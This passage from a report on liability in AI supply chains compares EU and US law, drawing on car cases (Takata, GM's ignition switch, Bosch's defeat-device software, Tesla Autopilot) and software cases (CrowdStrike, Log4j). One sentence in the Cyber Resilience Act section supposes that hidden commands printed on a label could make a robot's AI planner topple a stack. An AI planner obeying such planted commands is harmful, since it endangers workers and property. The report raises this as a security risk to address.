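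The bill would settle the dispute in *Garcia* about whether software is a product. It would help less with the question about Google, because its definitions concern AI *systems*, and a model provider could argue that only the integrator developed the system. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027 unless somebody reintroduces it.

Congress can also remove responsibility by passing a law that overrides state law, which is called *preemption*. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal funds from states that keep them. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, and Congress has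 passed no general law that displaces state AI rules. The suits that California and eight other states brought in the autumn of 2026 are based on state law.

Most of the dispute is about statutes that mention AI, but a broadly worded federal law could also reach tort claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients could not bring most state tort claims over a medical device that had passed the most demanding form of federal approval. Congress had assigned federal officials to check the device but had not given patients a federal claim to replace the one they lost. If Congress did the same for AI, it would create a hand-over gap between levels of government, and the warehouse worker could lose a claim that exists today without gaining another.

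### Where the American gaps differ from the European ones

| Problem | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to a company's goods | No claim under the directive | Usually a product liability claim, if the product damaged other property |
| Discrimination by a vendor's software | Claims mainly against the employer | Possible claim against the vendor as the employer's agent |
| Harm from an unreleased model | Outside the AI Act and the directive | Nuisance and unfair competition claims, still undecided |
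| Evidence held by another company | Disclosure from defendants, with national rules for others | Court orders can reach companies outside the lawsuit |
| Information for integrators before an accident | Documents under Article 53, and supplier agreements for some high-risk systems | Mostly whatever the contract provides |
| A bankrupt integrator | The model provider owes the full amount if it is liable | In some states, the provider owes only its own share |

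The logistics firm does better in America. Section 5 covers harm to property whether or not the owner is a business, so the firm could claim for €50,000 of broken stock, though not for the robot itself. The claim would also be cheaper to bring, because each side normally pays its own lawyers whatever the result, and some lawyers work for a share of the winnings. A claim worth €17,000 on average might therefore be worth pursuing if the firm could obtain the model provider's records early.

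Judges can close such gaps without waiting for a legislature, but only when someone sues, and a settlement can end the case before the court resolves the question. A robot maker deciding today how much to test a new version of its planner would learn little from *Garcia*. The EU's documentation rules have many gaps, but an integrator can read them before it builds the robot.

American law also protects injured people less when the integrator cannot pay. Suppose a worker's loss is $200,000, the robot maker is bankrupt and uninsured, and a jury finds the model provider 40% responsible. Under the EU directive, the provider would owe the full $200,000. Many American states have abolished or limited this liability for the full amount, and in a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the provider would owe $80,000. Workers' compensation would cover part of the rest, but a customer hurt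 by the same robot in a shop would not have that coverage.

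## What do defective car parts show about shared responsibility?

A modern car has more than 30,000 parts from many suppliers, the head of the parts maker Delphi told a U.S. Senate hearing (*Senate Hearing 113-715*). The carmaker sells the finished car and answers for it. The car industry therefore has a long record of how responsibility works in a supply chain with a strong final manufacturer. The best-documented cases are famous because something went badly wrong, so they are better evidence of how such a chain fails than of how often it does.

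### Two companies with a duty to recall

Under US law, a carmaker counts as the manufacturer of every part it installs at the factory. If one of those parts is dangerous, the carmaker must tell the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), then notify owners and repair the cars for free.

The supplier also has a duty to report. If it sold the part to only one carmaker, a report from either company is enough. If it sold the part to several, the supplier must report the defective part and each carmaker must report its own affected cars. For example, when the air bag maker Takata recalled its last 10 million front inflators, the Associated Press reported that the 14 carmakers that had bought them then had to identify the affected models and launch their own recalls.

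Either company can start the process, so this is the kind of backup Landau had in mind. But a company has to report only if it decides that a safety defect exists, and then within five working days. A supplier that sees returned parts and warranty costs, but no accident reports, may never reach that decision.

### Takata and the supplier that could not pay

Takata made inflators, the metal canisters that fill an air bag with gas during a crash. They used ammonium nitrate, which breaks down after years of heat and humidity. A degraded inflator can explode and spray metal fragments at the people in the car. NHTSA has confirmed 28 deaths in the United States and counts at least 400 alleged injuries. About 67 million air bags in vehicles from 19 manufacturers were recalled there, and Claims Journal (2024) put the number of recalled vehicles worldwide at more than 100 million.

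Takata knew its inflators did not meet the required specifications. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Takata Corporation Pleads Guilty, Sentenced to Pay $1 Billion in Criminal Penalties*, it gave carmakers false and manipulated test data from 2000 to 2015. Its executives continued to withhold the real results after inflators had begun to injure and kill people. To the extent that all 19 carmakers relied on Takata's figures, their number gave little protection. Doran's condition about independent backups describes this problem of shared information.

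Takata pleaded guilty in February 2017 and agreed to pay $1 billion, made up of a $25 million fine, $125 million for injured people and $850 million for carmakers. The carmakers' share comes to less than $13 for each of the 67 million American air bags. Four months later Takata filed for bankruptcy, and one research firm estimated its liabilities at $15 billion. Carrier Management (2017) reported that carmakers had paid most of the replacement costs by then, and that Honda, Takata's largest customer, expected difficulty recovering most of its claims.

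The carmakers also had to keep their failed supplier in business. About two-thirds of the 46.2 million inflators then under recall in the United States still needed repair, and Takata made many of the replacements. They therefore agreed to support Takata with up to $400 million during its bankruptcy by paying bills early and not withholding money they owed.

Injured people were less certain to be paid. Takata's American bankruptcy plan estimated injury and death claims at more than $1 billion, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. *Takata Bankruptcy Settlement Agreement Approved* reports that carmakers agreed to contribute up to $130 million towards compensation. Together with the $125 million from the criminal case, that would cover about a quarter of the estimate. Payment of the rest depended on Takata's remaining assets and any claims victims could bring against carmakers.

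After Takata went bankrupt, car owners still got free repairs, although some waited years for parts, because each carmaker had its own duty to recall. That duty protected owners only because the carmakers could afford the recalls. A small robot maker might not be able to replace a defective planner in every robot it had sold. If the company providing its model went bankrupt and switched off its servers, the robots would also stop working at once, whereas most cars with Takata air bags could stay on the road while their owners waited for repairs.

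### The ignition switch and the knowledge that did not travel

Delphi supplied the ignition switch that General Motors (GM) used in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars. The switch turned too easily, so the key could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then cut out and the front air bags could not inflate.

Before production began, Delphi found that the switch was too weak. Fortune (2014) reports that every set of samples Delphi tested in January 2002 fell below the specification for turning force. GM's engineer for the switch, Ray DeGiorgio, discussed the results with Delphi and approved the part anyway. Anton Valukas, the lawyer GM's board later hired to investigate, could not find anybody else at GM who knew.

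GM engineers noticed that cars were stalling but treated this as an inconvenience. According to *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), the engineers who investigated in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that the air bags would fail when the key slipped, so they debated whether each possible repair was worth its cost. GM rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*.

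In 2006 DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number, so GM's records listed two different switches as one part. For years, investigators could not explain why newer Cobalts had so many fewer air bag failures than older ones, and DeGiorgio told them he had never changed the part.

A state trooper, Keith Young, worked out the cause much sooner. After a crash in October 2006 killed two young women in Wisconsin, he concluded that the key had moved and that this had disabled the air bags. His report was in GM's files by February 2007, and GM sent a copy to NHTSA. Valukas told the U.S. Senate that nobody in GM's legal department opened the report until 2014. GM's investigators made progress only in 2013, when an expert working for a claimant took apart an old switch and a new one and compared them. Delphi's records had held part of the answer all along, and late in GM's own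 inquiry Delphi sent emails that pinpointed when the part had changed, according to Insurance Journal (2014).

GM recalled the cars in February 2014, about 20 months after its staff had connected the switch to the air bags. The lawsuit did what the recall system had failed to do, which supports the idea that liability can back up safety rules. It was slow, though, because the lawsuit came only after people had died.

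#### Was Delphi responsible?

Delphi's chief executive, Rodney O'Neal, told the Senate that his company bore no responsibility. He argued that GM had approved the lower turning force, which made it the final specification, and that carmakers control part numbers. Delphi's staff thought they were dealing with quality and warranty problems, and learned of the deaths only in February 2014. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, accepted that fitting parts together safely was GM's job.

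O'Neal's argument resembles the one that protected Komatsu in the Tennessee factory case. It is fairly strong on blame, because Delphi did tell its customer about the failed tests, but weaker on prevention. Delphi knew the switch was weak but not what happened to the air bags, while some people at GM knew about the air bags but not the switch. Neither company had to put the two facts together until somebody suspected a safety defect.

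GM paid a $900 million settlement to the US government. It also set up a compensation fund, which received 4,343 claims and paid $594.5 million on 399 of them, for 124 deaths and 275 injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM ignition switch fund pays out $594.5 million* (2015). Reuters put GM's total costs at more than $2 billion by then. Many victims might have received nothing without the fund, because GM's 2009 bankruptcy made claims over its earlier conduct hard to bring.

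Merging laws would not have prevented any of this. Delphi and GM were subject to the same recall law, with one regulator and a clear duty to report, but information did not flow properly within and between the companies. The warehouse robot's software record may not show a new version of the model, so it could mislead an investigator just as the unchanged part number did.

### Bosch and the buyer that misused its software

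Bosch made the engine control units, small computers that manage an engine, for Volkswagen's diesel cars. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had cheated in American pollution tests. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues analysed the software that made this possible. The software detected official laboratory tests, partly by comparing the car's progress with the standard test pattern. It kept the pollution controls fully on during a test and reduced them on ordinary roads.

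This component is more like a general-purpose model than an air bag or a switch is, because Bosch supplied it to many manufacturers and each adjusted it for its own cars. UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests* notes that the carmakers activated the cheating code by entering particular settings. An integrator similarly uses instructions to direct a model, and may direct it towards something the provider never wanted.

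How much Bosch knew is disputed. American states alleged that it programmed the software knowing that carmakers would use it to cheat, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *AG Tong Announces Multistate Settlements with Fiat-Chrysler and Bosch over Defeat Devices* (2019). Bosch settled without admitting this. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that German prosecutors found only negligent supervision and believed the carmakers' employees had taken the initiative. The prosecutors fined Bosch €90 million, made up of a €2 million penalty and €88 million for its estimated economic benefit, according to *Germany fines Bosch over 'dieselgate' role* (2019).

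Volkswagen paid far more than Bosch. Claims Journal (2022) put Volkswagen's costs at over $30 billion, while Bosch agreed to pay more than $400 million in earlier American settlements and another $25 million to California. Even with the German fine, Bosch's payments come to less than 2% of Volkswagen's costs. This split seems broadly fair if Volkswagen designed the fraud, but less fair if the states were right about what Bosch knew.

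The size of the contract also limits what anyone can expect a supplier to pay. Bosch settled with the states for $98.7 million, which it said was more than all its revenue from the control units in the cars concerned. A model provider that earns a few thousand euros from a robot maker is in the same position if one of the robots causes a million euros of damage.

The settlement also changed what Bosch had to do about its customers. Under the New York Supreme Court's *Civil Consent Order and Judgment* (2019), Bosch must:

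- check whether a customer's request for new emissions software is meant to defeat pollution tests, and keep a record of its decision for five years
- raise any concern with the customer and get approval from at least two senior employees before finishing the work
- tell the federal and Californian environmental regulators if it concludes that a carmaker has used its software to cheat

These duties suit a supplier that writes software to order and can discuss each request with the customer. A model provider with thousands of customers on standard terms sees their instructions but usually does not know what product they are for. It could screen automatically for obvious misuse, but a robot maker's ordinary request for a loading plan would look harmless. Bosch's duties also mainly concern deliberate cheating, so they would not help much with an integrator that failed to realise its product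 was dangerous.

### LG and a recall that the supplier paid for

In 2021 GM extended a recall to every Chevrolet Bolt, roughly 140,000 electric cars, after batteries had caught fire. The South Korean group LG had made the battery cells. The companies traced the fires to two manufacturing faults that could occur in the same cell: a torn tab and a folded separator, the thin layer that keeps the positive and negative sides apart. In October 2021 GM announced that LG would reimburse it for an estimated $1.9 billion of the recall's $2 billion cost.

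GM recovered about 95% of its costs from LG within months. LG, unlike Takata, was large enough to pay. The two companies were also building battery factories together, so a long dispute would have hurt both. Physical evidence also helped GM, because engineers could open a cell and see that LG had not made it as designed. GM had much weaker grounds for asking Delphi to pay for the ignition switch, because GM had approved a part that did not meet GM's own specification.

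The robot maker in the warehouse case would struggle to obtain the same result. Nobody agreed on how the model should handle stacked crates, so the model did not violate any specification. A bad plan also leaves no physical evidence like the torn tab. The robot maker could run the same request again, but this may be impossible if the provider has withdrawn that version of the model.

### How a safety standard divides the work

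O'Neal told the Senate that the industry had created a new standard for assessing how safety systems work together, instead of assessing one part at a time. He did not name it, but ISO 26262 fits the description. This international standard, first published in 2011, covers the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It is voluntary, though carmakers commonly require their suppliers to follow it.

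When a carmaker and a supplier develop a system together, the standard requires a *development interface agreement*. Each company appoints a safety manager, and the agreement lists the safety tasks, who is responsible for each, and which documents and test results the companies will exchange. Once production begins, each company must report any safety-related event it learns of. The table gives an invented example of such an agreement for the warehouse robot.

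| Task | Who does it | What the other company receives |
|---|---|---|
| Identify ways a plan could injure someone | Robot maker | A list of dangerous situations for the model provider to test |
| Test the model on stacked crates | Model provider | Results, including failures |
| Build a check that rejects dangerous plans | Robot maker | The limits that plans must respect |
| Approve a new version of the model | Robot maker | Notice and test results before the change |
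| Investigate a near miss | Both, led by the robot maker | Relevant records from each side |

The fourth task would have done most to prevent the warehouse accident. This kind of agreement is also more demanding than the supplier agreement in Article 25(4) of the AI Act, which can leave some safety tasks unassigned.

A development interface agreement might not have saved the people who died in the Cobalts. Delphi shared its test results, but the engineer who received them kept them to himself. The agreement works better if several people on each side see the results, including someone who is not trying to meet the production schedule.

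### Parts made without knowing the car

Some suppliers cannot sign such an agreement at the start because they do not yet know who will buy the part. A company that designs a computer chip for brakes, for example, may sell it to ten carmakers. ISO 26262 calls such a part a *safety element out of context*. The supplier writes down its assumptions about how buyers will use the part and designs it to meet the safety requirements that follow from them. Each buyer must then check that these assumptions hold in its own vehicle.

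Suppose the chip sends a warning when it detects an internal fault, and its maker assumes that the car will respond within 10 milliseconds. If the buyer's car takes 50 milliseconds, the buyer has to make the car respond faster, have the chip changed, or show that the longer delay is still safe.

A general-purpose model is also a component whose maker does not know what the final product will be. The documents that Article 53 requires serve a similar purpose to the chip maker's list. The comparison fails in several ways.

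The chip maker designs for a safety requirement, even if it had to assume one, while the model provider trains its model to be useful at many tasks and usually does not aim to meet any particular safety requirement for robots. The chip maker's assumptions are also about things a buyer can measure, such as temperature, voltage or response time. If the model provider wrote "the model reasons reliably about ordinary objects", the robot maker could test the model on a few thousand racks and still not know whether it would reason reliably about the next one.

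A chip also stays the same after the buyer has checked it, but a provider may change a model that runs on its servers, and the robot maker would then have to repeat its checks for every new version. ISO 26262 mainly covers faults, but a model can return a dangerous plan while running exactly as its provider trained it. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation.

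The method is more useful if the assumptions are about what surrounds the model. A provider could state that any plan may be wrong and that the integrator must have an independent check to stop dangerous movements. The robot maker can build this check and test it on stacked crates without understanding the model. This would be much harder for the emergency-call tool, because no simple rule can recognise every urgent call that the model has ranked as minor. The buyer of such a product has to depend on the model's quality.

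### When the driver shares the blame

A person who uses a product carelessly can share responsibility with its maker. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer and control speed, but the driver has to supervise it. McGee dropped his phone and bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

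McGee settled with the victims, who continued their case against Tesla. Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault and that the car was not defective, according to CBT News. In August 2025 a federal jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%.

| Part of the verdict | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total loss, as the jury assessed it | $129 million |
| Tesla's 33% share | $42.6 million |
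| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
| Total that Tesla owes | About $243 million |

Florida is one of the states where each defendant generally pays only its own share, so Tesla did not have to cover McGee's 67%. That share came to more than $86 million, far more than most drivers could pay. A manufacturer liable under the EU directive would owe full compensation but no punitive damages.

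In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement. Tesla's appeal was pending in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict. They argue that it would create a duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry, and that the punitive damages are excessive. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also supports Tesla. How large the punitive damages look depends on the comparison, since $200 million is almost five times Tesla's share of the loss but only about one and a half times the whole loss.

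The verdict is a warning to companies that rely on human oversight, because the jury held Tesla partly responsible even though McGee was plainly careless. Electrek points out that the jury heard Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot, which Tesla wanted to keep out of the trial. A company that sells an AI system by emphasising how much it can do may find it hard to argue later that users should have watched it constantly. But Tesla developed the driving software itself, so the case does not establish how a jury would divide the blame if Tesla had bought it from someone else.

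### One company that answers for the driving

Britain has tried to prevent this kind of dispute for cars that really do drive themselves. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, each vehicle authorised for self-driving must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, a company responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. It may be the carmaker or the software developer. The government must be satisfied that the company is reputable, financially sound and able to do the job. The Act also includes what Reed and colleagues call "effectively a driving test" for the vehicles.

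While an authorised feature is driving, the person in the driver's seat generally cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives. That person must take over when the car gives a proper signal to do so, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If the car is designed to travel without anyone in charge, a licensed operator also has duties.

A different law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, deals with compensation. The insurer pays the victim of a crash caused by a self-driving car, then seeks to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The victim does not have to find out whether the fault was in a sensor, the software or a map.

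The British system addresses some of the failures in the American cases. Checking the entity's finances makes a collapse like Takata's less likely, though it cannot rule one out. The entity remains responsible after the sale, even if an update makes the car unsafe. It also commits a crime if it withholds certain safety information from the authorities. However, naming the entity does not by itself make its suppliers share what they know. If it buys the driving software from another company, it has to obtain that information by contract, as GM did with Delphi.

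The Act would not have settled *Benavides* either. Autopilot needed constant supervision, so it would not have qualified as self-driving, and the driver would have had no immunity. Britain does forbid marketing that is likely to make people think a car can safely drive itself when it isn't authorised to, which deals with part of the problem. The government planned to start the full system in the second half of 2027, so there are no results to judge yet.

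### Which conditions do AI supply chains lack?

The car system protects people reasonably well when the final manufacturer can pay, knows which parts it used, and can make suppliers answer its questions. AI supply chains often don't meet these conditions.

| Condition | Evidence from cars | Typical position in an AI supply chain |
|---|---|---|
| The final manufacturer can pay if its supplier fails | Carmakers paid for most Takata repairs | The integrator may be much smaller than the model provider |
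| The buyer sets a specification for the part | LG reimbursed GM for cells with manufacturing faults | The provider sells the same model to everyone, with no specification for stacked crates |
| Every version has its own identity | One missing part number confused GM for years | A hosted model can change without any record in the product |
| The supplier also has a duty to report defects | Takata had to recall inflators as well as the carmakers recalling cars | The AI Act imposes no comparable duty on most model providers |
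| Safety tasks belong to named companies | ISO 26262 requires an agreement | Standard terms often leave the integrator with everything |
| The supplier depends on its customer | LG and GM had factories to build together | Losing one robot maker hardly affects a large model provider |

Some AI integrators, such as large carmakers and hospital groups, can negotiate for test results, advance notice of updates and a fixed version of the model. Conditions in the car industry can also fail. Takata's customers, for example, relied on false data.

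Repair is the one area where a hosted model has a clear advantage over a car. Carmakers needed years to replace tens of millions of Takata airbag inflators, one car at a time. A model provider could restore the previous version within hours if someone reports the fault and the provider has kept that version.

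## What do software failures and AI contracts show about who bears the loss?

Business customers tend to bear most of the loss from a software failure, even when the supplier plainly made the mistake, because software suppliers have had much more freedom than carmakers to decide in their contracts what they owe when their products fail. A carmaker cannot use a contract to escape its duty to recall a dangerous car. Model providers sell on terms similar to those of software suppliers.

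### Disclaimers, caps and the economic loss rule

A software contract usually limits the supplier's liability in several ways. A *disclaimer* removes promises about quality, typically by supplying the software "as is". An *exclusion* removes liability for whole kinds of loss, such as lost profits. A *liability cap* sets a maximum for whatever liability remains, often the fees the customer paid over the previous year.

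Suppose the robot maker pays €6,000 a year for its planner. A new version freezes every robot for a week, and the robot maker has to refund its customers €300,000. Even if the contract does not exclude that kind of loss, the cap limits the robot maker's recovery to €6,000, or 2% of its loss.

Some terms also limit what customers can find out or tell others. CrowdStrike's standard terms forbid customers from stress-testing its security software or publishing data on its performance, although customers may compare it with other products for their own use. A customer that finds a weakness may therefore be unable to warn others by publishing its results.

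A customer might try to get round the contract by suing for negligence. In the United States, the *economic loss rule* blocks many such claims, because it generally bars recovery in tort for financial loss without injury or damage to other property. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), companies that had chartered oil tankers sued the maker of the ships' turbines, which had broken down and damaged only themselves. The Supreme Court held that such a loss was a matter for contract law.

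The logistics firm could still claim for its broken stock, which is other property. But if the robots simply stopped and the firm missed a day's deliveries, it would have lost only money.

The arguments for the rule are much the same as those for leaving financial loss out of the EU directive, namely that businesses can negotiate over risk and that one error could cost more than a supplier can insure. The first argument is convincing for two large companies with lawyers, but it is weaker for a small firm that has to accept standard terms, and it fails for people who have no contract with the supplier.

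### CrowdStrike and Delta

CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs deep inside Windows to detect attacks. On 19 July 2024 the company sent its customers a file to help Falcon recognise a new attack technique. The file used 21 data fields, but the program that read it supplied only 20 values. When the program tried to read the missing value, Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's earlier tests had not caught the mismatch because they accepted anything in the last field.

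CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then the file had disabled more than eight million computers, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* (2025), and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Restoring the old version of a hosted model would likewise not undo the harm the new version had already caused.

Parametrix, which analyses risk for insurers, estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. It expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20% of that loss.

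Delta Air Lines was the worst-hit airline. It cancelled 7,000 flights, reset 40,000 servers by hand and estimated its losses at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed the slow recovery on Delta's ageing systems and its refusal of help. They have some evidence for this, since Delta took five days to restore its services, while American and United were almost back to normal within three.

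In October 2024 Delta Air Lines (2024) sued CrowdStrike in Georgia for breach of contract, fraud, gross negligence, computer trespass and a product defect, among other claims. In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe decided which claims could continue. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported that Delta could pursue much of its lawsuit, while Transportation Today reported that the judge had dismissed the bulk of it. The reports differ partly because some of the serious claims Delta kept may be worth very little money.

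Delta's gross negligence claim continues. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer, and the judge cited this allegation in her decision, Stempel of Reuters reports. The computer trespass claim also continues, because Delta alleges that CrowdStrike installed the update even though Delta had chosen not to receive automatic updates. Delta had withdrawn its product liability claim before the ruling. The judge rejected its fraud claim, at least for statements made before the companies signed their contract in June 2022.

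The judge did not accept Delta's general arguments against the economic loss rule. Delta and CrowdStrike were "successful, sophisticated business entities", she wrote, and could have agreed to avoid the rule. A claim can still survive if the supplier broke a duty that exists independently of the contract, such as one under Georgia's computer trespass statute. CrowdStrike reads the decision as allowing the gross negligence claim because Delta had alleged a "confidential relationship" between the companies, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage* (2025).

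An integrator that paid for a fixed version of a hosted AI model but received a new one could make a similar trespass claim under a statute like Georgia's. The robot maker could not make this claim, because its contract allowed the model provider to replace the model.

#### How much the cap could take away

Delta's contract caps CrowdStrike's liability and excludes indirect losses. CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, expects the cap to limit any award to "single-digit-millions of dollars", though no court has ruled on that. If the cap were $5 million and Delta proved a loss of $500 million, it would recover 1% of that loss. A lawyer quoted in *CrowdStrike's Terms* (2024) thought that smaller customers on the standard terms could expect no more than a refund of their fees.

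Courts in Georgia generally do not let a company use a contract to escape liability for gross negligence, so that claim is Delta's best chance of avoiding the cap. Delta will have to prove much more than an ordinary mistake. CrowdStrike (2026) reported to its investors that the parties were still gathering evidence in the spring of 2026.

CrowdStrike's own accounts suggest that it has borne little of the loss. Its *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026) records outage-related expenses, after insurance, of $60.1 million in the year to January 2025, $117.7 million in the following year and $18.1 million in the quarter after that. The total of about $196 million is less than 4% of Parametrix's estimate, and it includes legal and other professional fees that did not go to customers. CrowdStrike called its settlement offers to customers "immaterial", and its insurers are covering them in full.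 It separately gave customers packages intended to keep their business.

CrowdStrike's revenue in the quarter to April 2026 was 26% higher than a year earlier. Delta was still using CrowdStrike's Falcon software when the judge ruled on its lawsuit against the company. Customers may have decided that switching security software would be more expensive or riskier than staying.

#### Passengers who had no contract

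Passengers also sued CrowdStrike. They had no contract with the company and so had not accepted a cap on its liability, but a federal court in Texas dismissed their case in June 2025. A 1978 federal law deregulated air travel and barred states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services. According to CrowdStrike (2025), the judge held that the law also blocked state-law claims against an airline's software supplier. He reasoned that suppliers facing such claims would probably charge airlines more, as Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage* reports.

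In *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (2026), the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 20 May with the single word "affirmed". The passengers then asked the full court to rehear the case. Chiem (2026), in *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*, reports that they sought compensation for physical injuries as well as stress, so the economic loss rule was not the only obstacle.

Passengers can still ask their airline for a refund under federal rules. More than 3,000 passengers complained to the US Department of Transportation, which investigated Delta and later closed the case, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*. But a refund does not compensate someone who was injured while stranded. This looks like a hand-over gap between levels of government, because Congress removed state claims to protect competition between airlines and did not create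 a federal claim against suppliers.

### Log4j, a free component with nobody to sue

Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to record events. Volunteers maintain it through the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit. A flaw made public in December 2021 let an attacker take over a program by getting it to record a particular line of text. Log4j treated part of the line as an instruction, fetched code from an address the attacker chose, and ran it. On some services, an attacker could do this by typing the line into a chat window.

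Google's researchers found that the flaw affected more than 17,000 Java packages, about 4% of those in the main public repository. Most of these packages used Log4j only through other packages, so many companies did not know they were using it. A US government review board reported in July 2022 that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours responding to the flaw. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

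A business that suffered an attack could not realistically recover its losses from the volunteers. Under the Apache licence, they supply the component "as is" and exclude liability for damages as far as the law allows. The licence lets companies that redistribute the component sell a warranty for it, but only on their own behalf. The victim's best claim would normally be against the company that sold it the finished product, subject to the liability cap in their contract.

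There is a good case for protecting the volunteers from lawsuits. Most of the companies that used their work gave them nothing for it, and they would probably stop publishing it if every user could sue them, but somebody still has to check the component. In January 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission put the duty on the businesses that used Log4j, warning companies that they might break the law if they failed to fix known flaws such as this one. Many of these businesses first had to find Log4j in their own products.

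An integrator that builds on a free model is in a similar position, but the model's flaws may be harder to repair. The Log4j volunteers released a corrected version within days, then needed several more releases to fix related flaws. Nobody can correct a model's poor reasoning about stacked crates by changing a few lines of code, and retraining it may introduce different errors.

### How the Cyber Resilience Act responds

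The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 makes the manufacturer of a finished product responsible for the security of its components. The act covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network, except some products that have their own rules, such as cars and medical devices.

| Manufacturer's duty | Starts |
|---|---|
| Report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents to the authorities | 11 September 2026 |
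| Check that third-party components, including free ones, do not make the product insecure | 11 December 2027 |
| Keep a list of components, covering at least those the product uses directly | 11 December 2027 |
| Report a flaw in a component to whoever maintains it, and share any fix the manufacturer has written | 11 December 2027 |
| Deal with flaws throughout the support period, normally at least five years | 11 December 2027 |

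A manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning about an exploited flaw or severe incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The reporting duty also covers products on sale before the act's main rules begin. A manufacturer that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The duty to inform the maintainer is particularly useful because it sends information up the supply chain. Under the AI Act, model providers must write documents for integrators, but integrators have no general duty to tell the model provider about faults they find. If ten robot makers each found that a model mishandled stacked crates, none would have to report it to the company that could fix it for everyone.

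The act sets lighter duties for *open-source software stewards*, organisations that give lasting support to free software intended for commercial use. The Apache Software Foundation fits this description well. A steward must have a written security policy, cooperate with authorities and report some exploited flaws and incidents, but authorities cannot fine it. People who only contribute code to someone else's project have no duties under the act.

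It is too early to judge whether companies are complying. The duty to report is less than three months old, and the reports go to national cybersecurity teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, not to the public. ENISA's first analysis of trends in the reports is due by September 2028. Older evidence on how carefully companies check free components is discouraging. Sonatype, which runs the main Java repository, reported in 2024 that about 13% of Log4j downloads were still of vulnerable versions, almost three years after a fix became available.

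The act would help only partly with a planner, because it deals with flaws that an attacker can exploit. If somebody could topple a stack by printing hidden commands on a label, the robot maker would have to deal with that weakness. But the act does not treat it as a vulnerability if the planner topples the stack through bad reasoning alone.

The act also probably doesn't cover a general-purpose model that runs on another company's servers. It covers a product's remote software only if the manufacturer developed it or had it developed under its own responsibility. The robot maker must still assess the risks of connecting to the model, but the act would not make the model provider responsible for the robot's security.

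### What model providers' terms provide

Model providers have adopted many of the terms found in ordinary software contracts. The table compares the standard terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published for business customers in 2025. Both companies revise their terms often, and a large customer may be able to negotiate its own.

| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Liability cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months, with exceptions | Fees paid in the previous 12 months, with exceptions |
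| Claims against the customer that the provider covers | Certain intellectual property claims | Certain intellectual property claims |
| Restrictions on sensitive uses | Human review of high-stakes decisions, in areas including medicine, employment and product safety components | Human review and disclosure when the model gives consumers advice in areas such as health, law and finance |
| Changes to models | Customers can choose dated versions, which OpenAI eventually withdraws | At least 60 days' notice before Anthropic withdraws a public model |

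An *indemnity* is a promise to cover claims against the other party. An indemnity of this kind might protect the robot maker if a newspaper sued because the model had copied an article, but it would not if the worker sued over a broken leg. Customers also indemnify providers, for example against claims that arise from a use the provider has banned.

Physical injury is harder for a model provider to predict than copyright claims, which mostly depend on its own training data, and this reasonably explains the difference. But the integrator then bears the risk it has the least information about.

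OpenAI's restriction on product safety components could matter a lot to a robot maker. Under the AI Act, a planner can be a safety component because its failure would endanger people. A robot that carries out plans without human approval might therefore break OpenAI's policy, even if its maker considers the planner ordinary automation. OpenAI and the EU may mean different things by "safety component", so a robot maker would be wise to ask before relying on the model. Google's 2025 terms for developers using its Gemini models were stricter on medicine and prohibited use in clinical practice.

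A provider's right to withdraw a model also creates problems for makers of physical products. A manufacturer may have to keep a robot secure for at least five years, while its model provider promises only 60 days' notice before withdrawal. Buying a fixed version avoids surprise updates for a while, but the manufacturer eventually has to test a new version or find another supplier.

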